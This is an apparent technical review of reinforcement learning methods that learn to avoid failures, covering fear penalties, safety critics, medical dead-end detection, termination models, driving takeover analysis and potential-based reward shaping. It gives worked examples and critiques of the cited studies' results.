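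The agent has to walk along the pavement of a simulated street to a goal, seeing only what is in front of it. Stepping into the road ends the episode without a penalty. The memory was trained on 38 short sequences in which three actions led towards the road and 38 in which they did not. During learning, the network compares the agent's last three views with the stored sequences and subtracts a penalty from the reward if the resemblance to the dangerous ones exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold makes the agent react to vaguer similarities.

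The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that adjusts the policy directly. The table gives averages over five training runs of 1,000 episodes, with each episode limited to 150 steps.

| Version | Episode length | Fear penalty per episode | Reward from the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Memory of single images | 60.8 | 29.6 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 128.7 | 6.2 | 0.001 |
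| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135.4 | 3.6 | 0.000 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108.0 | 9.5 | 0.001 |

The version with single images, which resembles an earlier method of the team's, did worst. Its fear signal always produced at least a small penalty, so the agent was better off ending the episode early, as can happen with an ordinary penalty per time step. The penalty averaged about 0.49 per step. At that rate, an agent that survived all 150 steps would lose about 73, compared with the 30 it lost by stepping into the road.

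Sequences avoided this because most of the agent's behaviour did not match them. Low and middle thresholds lengthened the episodes. The highest threshold made them slightly shorter than with no fear, but the difference is about as large as the variation between runs. Sanchez and colleagues compare the effect of a low threshold to anxiety disorders, in which people react to harmless features of a threat. They also report that agents with a high threshold took more risks and so found the goal more often.

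Longer episodes do not mean that the agents learned the task. Their average reward never exceeded 0.001, while a method that started from a known good policy had reached 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the low reward partly to PPO's weak exploration. The staged examples discouraged one way of failing, but the agents still had to discover where to go.

### Learning from failures alone

A penalty for resembling failures might still guide an agent when failures are plentiful and successes rare, even if it discourages only certain mistakes. Wu and Cao (2025), in *On-Policy Reinforcement Learning From Failure via Sparse Reward Densification*, tested this on simulated robots. A random policy produced failed attempts, and people with a basic understanding of the task evaluated them. A second network, the discriminator D, then learned to tell the agent's current behaviour from these failures.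 It outputs a value close to 1 for state-action pairs that look unlike failures and close to 0 for those that look like them.

The new reward has three parts:

reward = r + λ₁ log D(s,a) + λ₃ / (1 + e⁻ᴬ)

The logarithm is close to 0 when D is close to 1, −0.7 when D is 0.5 and −4.6 when D is 0.01. The program calculates A from the first two parts. A is how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice in that state, so the last part favours promising actions.

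At the start, a nearly random agent behaves much like the stored failures, so D is close to 0.5 everywhere. As the agent's behaviour moves away from those failures, D approaches 1 and the penalty fades, leaving the task's own reward to guide learning. Unlike a fear model trained on fixed labels, the discriminator penalises the agent less as it improves.

In the University of Texas at San Antonio article *Can robots “fail forward”?*, Cao gives the example of a drone that fails to find its target. The drone should then try something quite different, such as another altitude, rather than fly the same route again a few feet to one side.

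Wu and Cao compared their method with plain PPO and with two methods that learn from expert demonstrations, using ten runs each. The next table shows the average returns (higher is better), with the better of the two demonstration methods in the third column.

| Task | Plain PPO | Expert demonstrations | Failures, with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,697 | 377 | 1,350 |
| Hopper | 2,413 | 3,571 | 3,488 |
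| Humanoid | 559 | 3,018 | 5,595 |
| Walker2D | 3,123 | 3,366 | 4,944 |
| HumanoidStandup | 125,179 | 93,214 | 94,601 |
| Pendulum | −1,267 | −879 | −1,008 |

Learning from failures was clearly best on two tasks, Humanoid and Walker2D. On two others it beat the demonstration methods, but plain PPO did better still. The results support the claim that failures can replace expensive demonstrations in some walking tasks, where the agent can learn much of what to avoid from random flailing. They do not show that learning from failures is generally better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

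Wu and Cao name three limitations. People disagree about what counts as a failure, their judgements suffer when they are tired or inexperienced, and in simple tasks a failure contains little information.

### Why successes matter too

Failed episodes can include good actions, which is a problem for methods that look up past failures. *Learning From Failures* (2026), one such method, stores the states and actions from episodes that ended in a collision or fall, together with the returns that followed, and treats lower returns as a sign of higher risk. Like clock-based labels, this measure can rate a good action as risky because of a later mistake.

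The problem is smaller if the program can recognise an error directly. *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), a paper on training language models, subtracts a penalty that grows each time a model repeats an error. It proves that this does not reduce the expected score on the task. The proof relies on penalising only repeated errors, so a correct answer never incurs the penalty.

A language model that works through many steps is harder to judge, since the only signal may be that the whole attempt failed. *PEARL* (2026) describes a simulated household task in which an agent opens a closed cabinet while looking for a cup, but later fails because it cools a mug instead. Opening the cabinet was reasonable, and successful attempts contain the same step. PEARL therefore groups similar actions from failures and from successes, and cancels the extra penalty for any failed group that matches a successful one.

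Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, achieve a similar cancellation by averaging. They address trap states, which are irrecoverable states defined by the agent's inability to ever reach its goal, rather than by a crash. If a robot pushes an object off a table, for example, the task is lost, but the environment may give no penalty and let the episode continue.

TW-CRL starts with successful demonstrations and adds the agent's own successes and failures as training goes on. It trains a network to predict a reward for each state, with a label of w(t) at step t of a success and −w(t) at step t of a failure:

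w(t) = 1 − [1 − (e^(αt) − 1) / (e^(αT) − 1)]ᵗ

T is the length of the episode, and α determines how late the weight w(t) rises. With T = 100 and α = 0.1, w(t) is 0.29 at step 50 and 0.97 at step 70. Li, Gao and colleagues present w(t) as the probability that a failed agent is already in a trap. Their formula applies the risk at step t to every earlier step, although they assume the risk was lower then. Using each step's own risk instead gives only about 0.41 at step 70, so the labels place the trap earlier than the stated assumptions justify.

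If successes and failures pass through a state equally often and at the same time, its labels cancel and it gets a reward of 0. If nine failures pass through it for each success, its reward is −0.8 times w(t). Early in training, when failures are common, even a state that is necessary for success can therefore get a negative reward.

Li, Gao and colleagues tested TW-CRL on eight tasks, with five runs each, against six methods that mostly learn from demonstrations. It had the highest average return on seven tasks and nearly matched the best on the eighth. The margin was largest in a maze with traps and a changing goal position, where TW-CRL averaged 201, compared with 114 for the next best method. On a simple task of driving a car up a hill, it averaged 94.2 against 94.0. In another maze, agents found a shortcut that none of the demonstrations had used.

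In two of the mazes, the team also trained versions with only successes or only failures. Both learned more slowly than the full method and finished with slightly worse results, but still did better than the underlying learning algorithm without demonstrations. This agrees with Cao's remark in the UTSA article that a mixture of failures and demonstrations gives better results than failures alone. Replacing w(t) with a constant also worsened results, especially in the harder maze.

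A weakness of the method is that it assumes every failed episode ends in a trap, even if the episode was truncated because the agent ran out of time. If an episode were cut off one step before the goal, the states beside the goal would receive labels close to −1, though later successful episodes could outweigh them.

### A robot that avoids old ruptures

Avoiding past failures was especially useful to a robot that lifts single molecules, because it had little time to learn. Leinen, Esders and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous robotic nanofabrication with reinforcement learning*, used the tip of a scanning probe microscope to pull molecules out of a layer on a silver surface. The tip bonds to one end of a molecule and moves upwards in steps of a tenth of an ångström, each in one of five directions. On most paths, the bond breaks before the molecule comes free, and the molecule drops back into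 place.

The agent knew only the position of the tip. It received 0.01 for each step, −1 for a rupture and 1 for lifting the molecule out. The shape of the tip could change at any time and make past experience partly useless, so the agent had to succeed within a limited number of attempts. In a simulation, a standard algorithm typically needed more than 150 attempts.

Leinen and colleagues gave the agent a model of the task that recorded every position at which the bond had ruptured. Because each action moves the tip by a known amount, the program could invent steps near places the tip had visited and assign −1 to any that ended at a known rupture point. These invented steps made up 90% of the training data.

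They also changed how the agent passes values back. Its algorithm, a relative of Q-learning, averages the next state's Q-values over all actions, with weights proportional to exp(Q/T), instead of using the highest one. With a small positive temperature T, the best action dominates the average. A rupture then hardly lowers the values of earlier states, because a neighbouring action usually avoids it narrowly. The agent tries almost the same path again and fails in almost the same place.

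During training, the team set T to −0.1, which gives the lowest values the greatest weight. If one action has a value of 0.3 and another −0.7, the second gets about 22,000 times the weight of the first. The low value therefore spreads back even through states from which the agent could still escape, and the agent moves away from the whole region. T was positive, as usual, when the agent chose its actions.

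This deliberately makes the values too pessimistic. An agent that stays farther from known ruptures is more likely to miss a narrow path that works, and the training temperature controls this trade-off. In simulation, the two changes together greatly sped up learning, enough for the agent to remove molecules with the real microscope.

Leinen and colleagues then tested in simulation whether a record of ruptures would be enough without reinforcement learning. After a random first attempt, the agent simply stayed as far as possible from every previous rupture. Despite considerable experimentation, it got stuck in dead ends and never lifted the molecule. A position can be far from every known rupture and still be a dead end, so distance alone is not enough to identify one. A Q-function can learn to identify dead ends because the value of each position depends on what the agent can reach from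 there.

Agents that had solved the task once with one tip also needed fewer attempts on average with a new tip than agents that started from random weights. In their first ten attempts with the new tip, the experienced agents mostly explored the quarter of possible directions through which almost all successful paths ran.

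## Finding which actions caused the crash

A label that depends only on the time left before a crash can assign more blame to late but correct braking than to the delay that made it necessary. It can also miss a fatal action taken long before the crash. Suppose a car turns onto an icy downhill road, brakes correctly all the way down and slides into a wall 60 steps after the turn. The bell-curve label assigns almost no blame to the turn, and a fear radius of 20 steps excludes it.

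Chance makes the cause of a crash even harder to find. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) points out that the same failure can follow from a wrong decision or from a right one followed by bad luck. To tell which, a designer needs to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

### Replaying the crash

In a simulator, a program can sometimes test directly which actions caused a crash by restoring an earlier state and letting the agent choose again. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does this for agents built on language models. For each step of a failed run, the program keeps the earlier actions, samples a new action at that step and lets the run finish. It repeats this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run.

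Replaying a run from an early step also resamples every later action, so the replay may prevent the failure by changing a different decision. A large improvement therefore does not prove that the early step caused the failure. To account for this, the method attributes the failure to the latest step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference.

The car in the earlier example needs 25 metres to stop but starts braking only 20 metres from a pedestrian. Replays that brake at 26 metres avoid the crash, and replays from 24 metres never do, so the method attributes the crash to the decision at 26 metres. But this works only if the agent sometimes brakes there. If its policy never does, every replay from that point ends in the same crash, and the method can't identify the mistake.

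Assigning blame is also difficult when a failure has two causes. Suppose a car crashes only if it enters a bend too fast and then steers too late. If the program tests each mistake by correcting it and keeping the other, each looks fully responsible, and the total blame is about twice what it should be. If it also resamples the other decision, each mistake can look irrelevant.

The survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a way to remove the effect of luck. The program infers the random events behind a recorded run, holds them fixed and changes only the action. If its model of those events is right, any difference in the return comes from the action.

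Replays require a lot of computation. With 30 replays per step, analysing a 200-step run that ends in a crash takes 6,000 partial runs, or about 600,000 simulated steps. And a real car cannot go back to an earlier state. Most methods therefore try to learn from ordinary experience which actions are dangerous.

### Safety critics

A safety critic is a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future failure for each state-action pair. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained one by bootstrapping, with a rule similar to Q-learning:

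- target = 1, if s is a failure state
- target = γ_safe × Q_safe(s′,a′), in every other case

Here a′ is the action the agent's policy takes in the next state, and γ_safe is a separate discount factor for danger. The calculation does not use the task's rewards.

Suppose γ_safe is 0.9 and a car passes through states A, B and C before it hits an obstacle. At A it can still stop in time, but at B and C it is too late. The critic's scores are then:

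- At C, every action leads to the crash and scores 0.9.
- At B, every action leads to C and scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.
- At A, driving on leads to B and scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, while braking scores 0.

Braking at B has a high score, but so does every other action at B, so the scores don't favour any alternative. The scores differ between actions only at A, where the decision mattered. Along this one failed run, the critic's scores match the geometric labels that Moazami and Doerschuk used. Unlike those labels, the scores also reflect runs in which the car braked at A and survived.

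Discounting makes the score depend partly on time again. Srinivasan and colleagues use it to limit how far back the failure signal travels. With γ_safe = 0.9, the turn onto the icy road scores only 0.002, so a rule that rejects actions scoring above 0.2 would allow it. With γ_safe = 0.99, the turn scores 0.55 and the rule would reject it.

The score also depends on how the agent behaves later. If an action leads to A, where the current policy drives on half the time, the action scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.729, or about 0.33, even though the mistake comes afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that data from early, reckless policies can make cautious actions look unsafe in this way. Their method, SQRL, blocks any action that scores above a threshold and trains the critic on recent runs of this restricted policy. Once the policy stops driving on at A, the earlier action's score falls to 0.

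SQRL first trains the policy and the critic on an easier task, where failures do little harm, then moves both to a harder one. At each step it draws several actions from the policy, discards those the critic scores above the threshold, and chooses among the rest. If it discards them all, it takes the one with the lowest score.

The team tested this in three simulations. A four-legged robot that had practised walking at 0.3 metres per second learned to walk at 0.4 while falling in about 5% of attempts. Without the critic, it fell about three times as often. In a navigation task, the agent could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a long detour. It took the detour with a threshold of 0.05 and the bridge with a threshold of 0.2. A robot hand that had to rotate a cube dropped it less often with the critic but did the task less well, because the critic was too cautious.

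Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the restricted policy's discounted probability of failure stays below the threshold. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. In a deterministic task, the second assumption rules out irrecoverable states, so the guarantee doesn't cover a car that is going too fast to stop.

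### Actions that lead to dead-ends

In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied patients in intensive care. Their method centres on dead-ends, which are states from which a patient will die whatever the doctors do. Hospital records contain too little experimentation to determine which treatment is best, so they tried to identify treatments to avoid.

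Their rule limits how often a policy may choose a dangerous treatment. If a treatment leads to a dead-end or to immediate death with probability λ or more, the policy should choose it with probability at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80% chance of such an outcome should therefore make up no more than 20% of choices.

Nobody can list the dead-ends in advance, so the team estimates the danger with Q-learning. The reward is −1 for death and 0 for everything else, and there is no discounting. If Q_D is the exact solution, then

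−Q_D(s,a) = P_D + F_D + M_D

P_D is the probability that the treatment leads to a dead-end, and F_D is the probability that it leads to immediate death. M_D is the probability that the patient avoids both but dies later despite the best possible care. Suppose P_D is 0.3, F_D is 0.1, and the remaining 60% of patients have a 10% risk of death under the best care. M_D is then 0.06, so the treatment's total risk is at least 0.46. Fatemi and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies their rule if it chooses each treatment with probability at most 1 + Q_D, which is 0.54 here.

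Later mistakes do not lower a treatment's value under this measure, because the value is calculated assuming the best possible choices after the treatment. The value also doesn't depend on the time to failure, so the turn onto the icy road would get a value of −1 however long the car slid before crashing.

The rule itself is less convincing. If one treatment kills half of the patients and another is safe, the rule still allows a policy to choose the deadly one half of the time. And if the only two treatments each carry a 60% risk, the rule limits each to a probability of 0.4, which no policy can satisfy because its probabilities must add up to 1.

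The team applied the method to the records of 19,611 patients with sepsis, 1,881 of whom died. They divided the records into four-hour steps and the treatments into 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A second network estimated the chance of recovery, as a check on the death network. The team red-flagged a patient's state if the median value across the 25 treatments was below −0.25 on the death network and below 0.75 on the recovery network.

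In the test data, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments that dying patients received 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of the 282 patients who died, or about eight people at most, as being in a dead-end up to 48 hours before death. Long-lasting flags separated the patients who died from the survivors more clearly, since 32.6% of those who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

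A red flag is far from proof of a dead-end. In theory, a dead-end has a value of exactly −1, while the threshold of −0.25 corresponds to a 25% risk of death under the best care. Fatemi and colleagues caution against treating the flags as exact dead-ends.

It is also unclear how much the treatments contributed to the deaths. Doctors tend to give stronger drugs to sicker patients, so a treatment can look dangerous because of the condition that prompted it. The networks can correct for this only to the extent that the 44 recorded measurements capture how ill a patient was. The team did not test the method at a second hospital or ask clinicians to review the method's recommendations, and left the causal question to later work.

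In a follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) argue that the original method can be too optimistic because it looks only at the average outcome. They estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and judge each treatment by the average of the worst fraction α of its outcomes. Their method gave warnings 10 hours earlier on average and raised detection by 20%.

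It is unclear why the distribution should help. A patient either dies or survives, so an exact calculation would divide the probability of death by α, capped at 1. With α = 0.1, a 3% risk would become 30%. A stricter threshold on the original estimate would have the same effect. Some of the improvement may instead come from another change, a penalty that lowers the estimated value of treatments the data do not cover.

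### Striking out actions for good

All these estimates can rise and fall as new data arrive. *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability* (Ameloot, 2016) proposes a much cruder algorithm, A-learning, which permanently treats an action as dangerous once it has marked it as such.

The agent sees each state only through a set of features, such as "obstacle on the left". It begins with a list of every possible pair of feature and action, and may take any action that the list allows for at least one visible feature. Two events count against an action:

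- The agent receives an aversive signal, such as a crash.
- The agent reaches a blocked state, in which the list no longer allows any action.

In either case, the program permanently removes the action for every feature that was visible when the agent took it, then restarts the task.

This rule works backwards from a crash to the actions that led to it, without using numerical values. Suppose the icy road consists of three states with two possible actions in each, and every action leads to the next state or, from the last state, to a crash. If each state has its own feature, the agent rules out both actions in the last state after two crashes. The next two runs stop when they reach that blocked state, and the agent rules out both actions in the middle state. After two more runs, it has ruled out both actions in the first state. On the seventh run it rules out the turn onto the road, so it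 has learned to avoid the road after two crashes and five early restarts.

The list is finite and can only shrink, so it eventually stops changing. With 50 features and 5 actions, for example, the program can strike out at most 250 pairs. Ameloot calls the final list a fixed point. If the final list still allows an action in a start state, every later run from that state avoids aversive signals and blocked states, because reaching either would make the program strike out another pair.

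Ameloot also proves that A-learning never destroys a working strategy, meaning a set of state-action pairs that never produces an aversive signal and always includes an action for the next state. The first pair the program removed from such a set would have to have caused an aversive signal or led to a blocked state. It cannot have caused an aversive signal, by definition, and the next state cannot have been blocked, because all the strategy's other pairs were still on the list.

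These guarantees hold even if the environment changes its responses. In one example, an action gives a reward of 5 for 800 uses, then −10 for the next 800, and so on. Q-learning with a fixed step size keeps changing its estimate, whereas A-learning removes the action at the first aversive signal.

But A-learning also eliminates actions that led to a crash only through bad luck. If every way of driving carries some risk of an accident, none counts as a strategy, and enough experience will eliminate them all. Coarse features cause a similar problem, because when an action is dangerous in one state, A-learning removes it from every state that looks the same. The agent also cannot tell when it has reached the fixed point, since a long period without changes may only mean that it has not yet met the next danger.

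### When an observer stops the agent

Sometimes no single action deserves the blame. A passenger may tolerate one sharp lane change but ask the car to stop after several. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this with a termination decision process. An observer assigns a cost to each action, adds up the costs and ends the episode at each step with probability

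1 / (1 + exp(b − C))

C is the total cost so far, and b sets the observer's patience. With b = 5, the probability is 0.7% at first, 12% after three mistakes that cost 1 each, and 50% after five.

The agent sees the stops but not the costs. To infer the costs, Tennenholtz and colleagues cut each run into overlapping windows of recent steps, one ending at each step. They label a window 1 if the observer stopped the agent at the window's last step and 0 otherwise. They then train a network to assign a cost to every state-action pair so that the sum of the costs in each window predicts its label as well as possible.

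Windows that end without a stop help the network identify harmless actions. If the car changed lanes just before a stop, but lane changes also appear in many windows without one, the network gives them a low cost. If tailgating appears mostly in windows that end in a stop, its cost rises, even when it occurred well before the end. The team proves that the error for each pair shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. Learning is harder when the probability of a stop is close to 0 or 1, because one more mistake then hardly changes that probability.

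The practical algorithm, TermPG, gives the agent the estimated total cost and uses it to set the discount factor. If the chance of termination at the next step is 12%, future rewards lose 12% of their value. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid costly actions, even without a separate penalty. To avoid discouraging exploration, TermPG trains three cost networks and uses the lowest estimate.

The team tested TermPG in a driving game, where the agent earned rewards for overtaking, and in four simplified Atari games. In one version of the driving game, the observer disliked the car collecting coins. In another, a model imitated five people who had marked 512 moments when they would have stopped the car. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, excluding penalties.

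| Task | Termination penalty only | TermPG | TermPG, costs also subtracted from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, avoiding coins | 5.9 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| Driving, imitated human stops | 7.4 | 8.3 | 11.8 |
| Space Invaders | 7.6 | 9.7 | 7.7 |
| Seaquest | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Breakout | 0.5 | 8.2 | 2.3 |
| Asterix | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

TermPG beat the direct penalty in every task, although in three the difference was within the variation between runs. Also subtracting the inferred costs from the reward helped in three tasks and hurt in the other three.

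Most of the benefit came from the discount factor. Without it, TermPG scored lower in all six tasks and did no better than the direct penalty in five of them. In Breakout its score fell from 8.2 to 0.5. Knowing which actions had annoyed the observer helped the agent mainly by letting it predict how long the episode would last.

The model suits stops by an impatient passenger better than physical crashes, because in the model the risk of a stop rises as soon as the agent makes a mistake. After the turn onto the icy road, 60 uneventful steps would count as evidence that the turn was harmless. With the 30-decision window the team used in the driving game, the turn would no longer be in the record by the time of the crash. Because the model adds the costs together, it also cannot represent two actions that are dangerous only in combination.

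### Advice for the last ten seconds

A designer who knows what usually goes wrong can skip the search for a cause and tell the agent what to do differently. Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, did this for Roach, an agent that drives in the CARLA simulator. They added an exploration loss to PPO, which pulls the policy towards a fixed piece of advice over the last 100 steps of an episode, or 10 seconds. The advice depends on how the episode ended:

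- After a collision, or after running a red light or stop sign, Roach should slow down.
- After getting blocked, it should accelerate.
- After leaving its route, it should try a wider range of steering angles.

The advice is a probability distribution over actions. On a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), its mean is −0.43 for a collision and 0.43 for a blocked car. The loss grows with the distance between this distribution and the policy's.

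The exploration loss still assigns blame by timing, since it gives all 100 steps the same training signal. But it avoids the worst error of this approach, because a car that braked too late learns to brake earlier.

Fixed advice depends on the designer correctly guessing the cause of the crash. The 100 steps would include the turn onto the icy road, but the advice after a collision changes only the speed, so it would not correct the turn. The advice would also be wrong for a car that was hit from behind because it had braked for no reason.

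After 10 million training steps, Roach drove better than CARLA's built-in autopilot. This result depended on the whole design, including a detailed overhead view of the traffic, so it does not show how much the exploration loss contributed. *Hierarchical Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Mid-level Input Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2023) uses the same loss to train agents that also learn from demonstrations.

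### Why the driver took over

When a self-driving car makes a mistake on a real road, a safety driver often takes over before it crashes. Takeovers are rare, and some have nothing to do with a mistake by the car. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to find the reason for each takeover before using it for training.

The program looks for the moment when another road user did something the agent had not met in training. A predictive model learns from the agent's past experience how vehicles and pedestrians usually move. For each one in the recording, the model generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. If the real position has a probability below 0.01%, the program counts the state as unfamiliar. It treats the period from the first unfamiliar state until the driver steps in as the reason for the takeover. If it finds no unfamiliar state, it does not train on the case.

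The agent then practises in a simulation that starts when the cause of the crash begins. In some runs, the road users repeat their recorded behaviour, and in others they react to the car so that the agent doesn't just memorise one scene.

Zhou and colleagues reconstructed 100 cases in which a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road and 100 in which an overtaking vehicle cut in. They trained on fewer than 5% of each type. The table compares DRARL with direct training on the recordings and with a version that randomly chose when the reason began. A car passed if it neither crashed nor got stuck.

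| Training method | Rushing pedestrian or cyclist: crashed / passed | Vehicle cutting in: crashed / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 45% / 55% | 42% / 58% |
| Random start | 12% / 49% | 35% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 82% | 6% / 81% |

With a random start, the car avoided many crashes by stopping, and it got stuck in 39% of the pedestrian and cyclist cases. DRARL reduced this to 18%. In a further test, the policy hardly improved when practice runs started at the moment of the takeover, because the mistake had usually already happened by then. Starting as early as possible wasn't best either.

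This is direct evidence that finding the right moment matters more than staying close to the failure. However, DRARL identifies only the surprising event that led to the failure, so the agent must still work out which of its actions was wrong. DRARL also assumes that agents fail only in unfamiliar situations, so if a car mishandles a familiar one, the program will find no reason for the failure and discard the case.

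### Estimating risk from driving logs

*CRRL* (Fatima, Ellefsen and Moonen, 2026) uses a causal model to teach a simulated car to recover from failures. Whenever the car collides, leaves the road or gets stuck, a rule-based module takes control and tries a few simple manoeuvres, such as reversing. A Bayesian network, which stores how likely each event is given others, estimates the risk of collision from the car's speed, steering, throttle and distance to other vehicles.

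During recovery, the agent receives a bonus of 0.5 × (1 − P), where P is the estimated risk. In the team's example, reversing to the left has a risk of 0.72 and a bonus of 0.14, while reversing straight has a risk of 0.35 and a bonus of about 0.33. The agent therefore gets feedback at every step, even if no collision follows.

P is an ordinary conditional probability, although Fatima and colleagues describe the network as causal. It measures how often collisions accompanied an action in the logs, which can differ from how often the action would cause a collision. If cars in the logs braked hardest when a crash was already close, hard braking could look dangerous. Taking speed and distance into account reduces this problem but removes it only if they capture everything that made the cars brake.

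The team tested a straight road, a roundabout and a T-junction, with 20 episodes per version. Adding the recovery module to an existing policy made driving on the straight road worse, because the policy tended to steer the car right back into danger. After training with the module and the risk bonus, the distance travelled rose from 22.3 to 38.8 metres on the straight road, from 33.0 to 47.7 metres on the roundabout and from 9.5 to 23.7 metres at the T-junction.

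It is unclear how much of this came from the causal model, because the improved policy, unlike the older one, had also trained with the recovery module. Training a policy with the module but without the risk bonus would have separated the two effects. Using the network to choose recovery manoeuvres after training made little further difference.

The new system had 155% to 607% more collisions than the original policy without recovery. On the straight road, collisions rose from 0.85 to about 4 per episode. Fatima and colleagues attribute this mainly to the recovery manoeuvres, and the two policies that used the same module did not differ significantly in collisions.

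The rewards may not help either. A car in recovery can earn up to 1.5 more per step than it would at the same speed in normal driving. Over the maximum of 30 steps, this adds up to as much as 45, which is more than the collision penalty of 20.

### One bad contact

Blame can also spread too widely when the learning algorithm scores states instead of actions. PPO normally uses a critic that estimates V(s), the expected return from a state under the current policy. In *Learning from Relative Action Credit for Escaping Local Minima*, Minelli, Turrisi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a peg and insert it into a hole. If the arm knocks the peg over, the critic lowers its estimate for the surrounding states. The agent may then avoid the whole approach, even though only the last contact was wrong.

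Their remedy is a critic that estimates Q(s,a) instead. At each step, the program draws 32 actions from the policy and compares the action that the robot took with their average:

relative credit = Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,aᵢ) over the 32 actions

If the average score at the moment of contact is 0.7 and the clumsy push scores 0.1, the push gets a credit of −0.6. A few steps earlier, all the actions may lead towards the peg about equally well, so the robot's choice there gets a credit close to 0 and isn't penalised for the bad contact that follows.

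The program combines this credit with PPO's usual signal, which measures how the rest of the run turned out. The two often have opposite signs, so adding them can cancel out what the agent should learn. Minelli and colleagues therefore compare the action with the best or worst of the 32 actions, depending on the sign of PPO's signal. They also keep the policy from becoming too predictable, so that the 32 actions differ enough to compare.

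In simulation, over five training runs, plain PPO learned to reach, grasp and lift the peg but never inserted it. The new method got past this point after about 650 training iterations and reached about 95% of the maximum return. Giving plain PPO the same minimum amount of randomness did not reliably solve the problem, so extra exploration cannot explain the whole improvement. But Minelli and colleagues measured only the rewards, not how either critic distributed blame after a bad contact. The improvement may also come from solving the other problem they describe, in which every run reaches the same partial solution and a critic that scores only states can no longer distinguish better actions from worse ones.

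## How failure penalties distort the learned policy

A penalty for failure or danger can change which policy is best, so that even an agent that learns perfectly does something the designer did not want. It can also leave the best policy unchanged but stop the agent from finding it. More training can't solve the first problem and doesn't always solve the second.

### A safe path beside a cliff

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching a goal at the far end of a clifftop. The path along the edge takes 10 steps, and a detour inland takes 20. The agent always moves where it chooses, so the edge path is safe. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 91.4 for the edge path and 82.6 for the detour.

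The designer now subtracts λ for every step that ends next to the drop. The first eight steps of the edge path do, and their discounted penalties add up to 7.7λ. If λ is above about 1.1, the agent takes the detour. If there is no detour and λ is above about 11.8, the agent never sets out for the goal.

A crash penalty, however large, would not have this effect, because an agent on the edge path never falls. But a danger penalty also lowers the return of policies that come close to failure without failing. The λε bound on lost reward is little help here, since the best policy spends most of its journey in danger states.

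Whether the detour is too cautious depends on the real risk. Suppose the agent slips over the edge once in every 1,000 steps beside it. A crash penalty above about 1,040 then makes the detour the best choice, which is correct if a fall really is that bad. But a danger penalty of 1.2 per step produces the same detour even if the agent can never slip.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

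In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of extra reward that cannot change the best policy. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, the designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this to the reward for each step:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and loses by moving to one with a lower potential. Over an episode these gains and losses almost all cancel, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. After T steps, the discounted total is

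γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the first term is zero, the return of every policy that starts in s₀ changes by −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Similarly, each Q(s,a) becomes Q(s,a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other extra reward based on single transitions preserves the best policies in every task.

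In a task that never ends, discounting shrinks γᵀΦ(s_T) to zero as long as the potential is bounded. In an episode that terminates, every terminal state must instead have a potential of zero, a condition Grześ supplied in 2017. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step removes the potential added by the previous step, but no step follows the last one, so any potential left there stays in the return.

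*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) sets the potential to zero on the last step of every episode, which is correct if the time limit is part of the task. If the limit exists only for training, the target still includes the estimated value of the next state, which already contains −Φ(s′), so the reward must keep γΦ(s′) for the two to cancel. If danger states have negative potentials, leaving out γΦ(s′) gives the agent a bonus for being in danger when time runs out.

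Most rewards that designers add do not have this form, so they carry no such guarantee. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write reward functions for small grid worlds. In one world, where the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding lava, it succeeded in 64.4% of episodes without extra rewards and 38.2% with the language model's first reward function, over ten training runs.

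One common fault was that agents could collect the extra rewards without completing the task, like the agent that waits beside its goal instead of entering it. The success rates do not show whether the lava agents had a different best policy or just learned more slowly. Extra rewards did help on a task with a key and a locked door, where success rose from 2.3% without them to 97.6% after the language model had revised its rewards using feedback from short training runs.

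### Using a danger score as a potential

A danger score F between 0 and 1 fits this scheme if the designer sets Φ = −λF, where λ is the fear factor. The table compares the resulting extra rewards with those from a plain danger penalty, for λ = 10 and γ = 0.99. F is 1 in danger states and 0 elsewhere, and the crash has a potential of zero.

| Step | Plain danger penalty | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|
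| From safety into danger | −10 | −9.9 |
| From one danger state to another | −10 | +0.1 |
| From danger back to safety | 0 | +10 |
| From danger to a crash | −10 | +10 |

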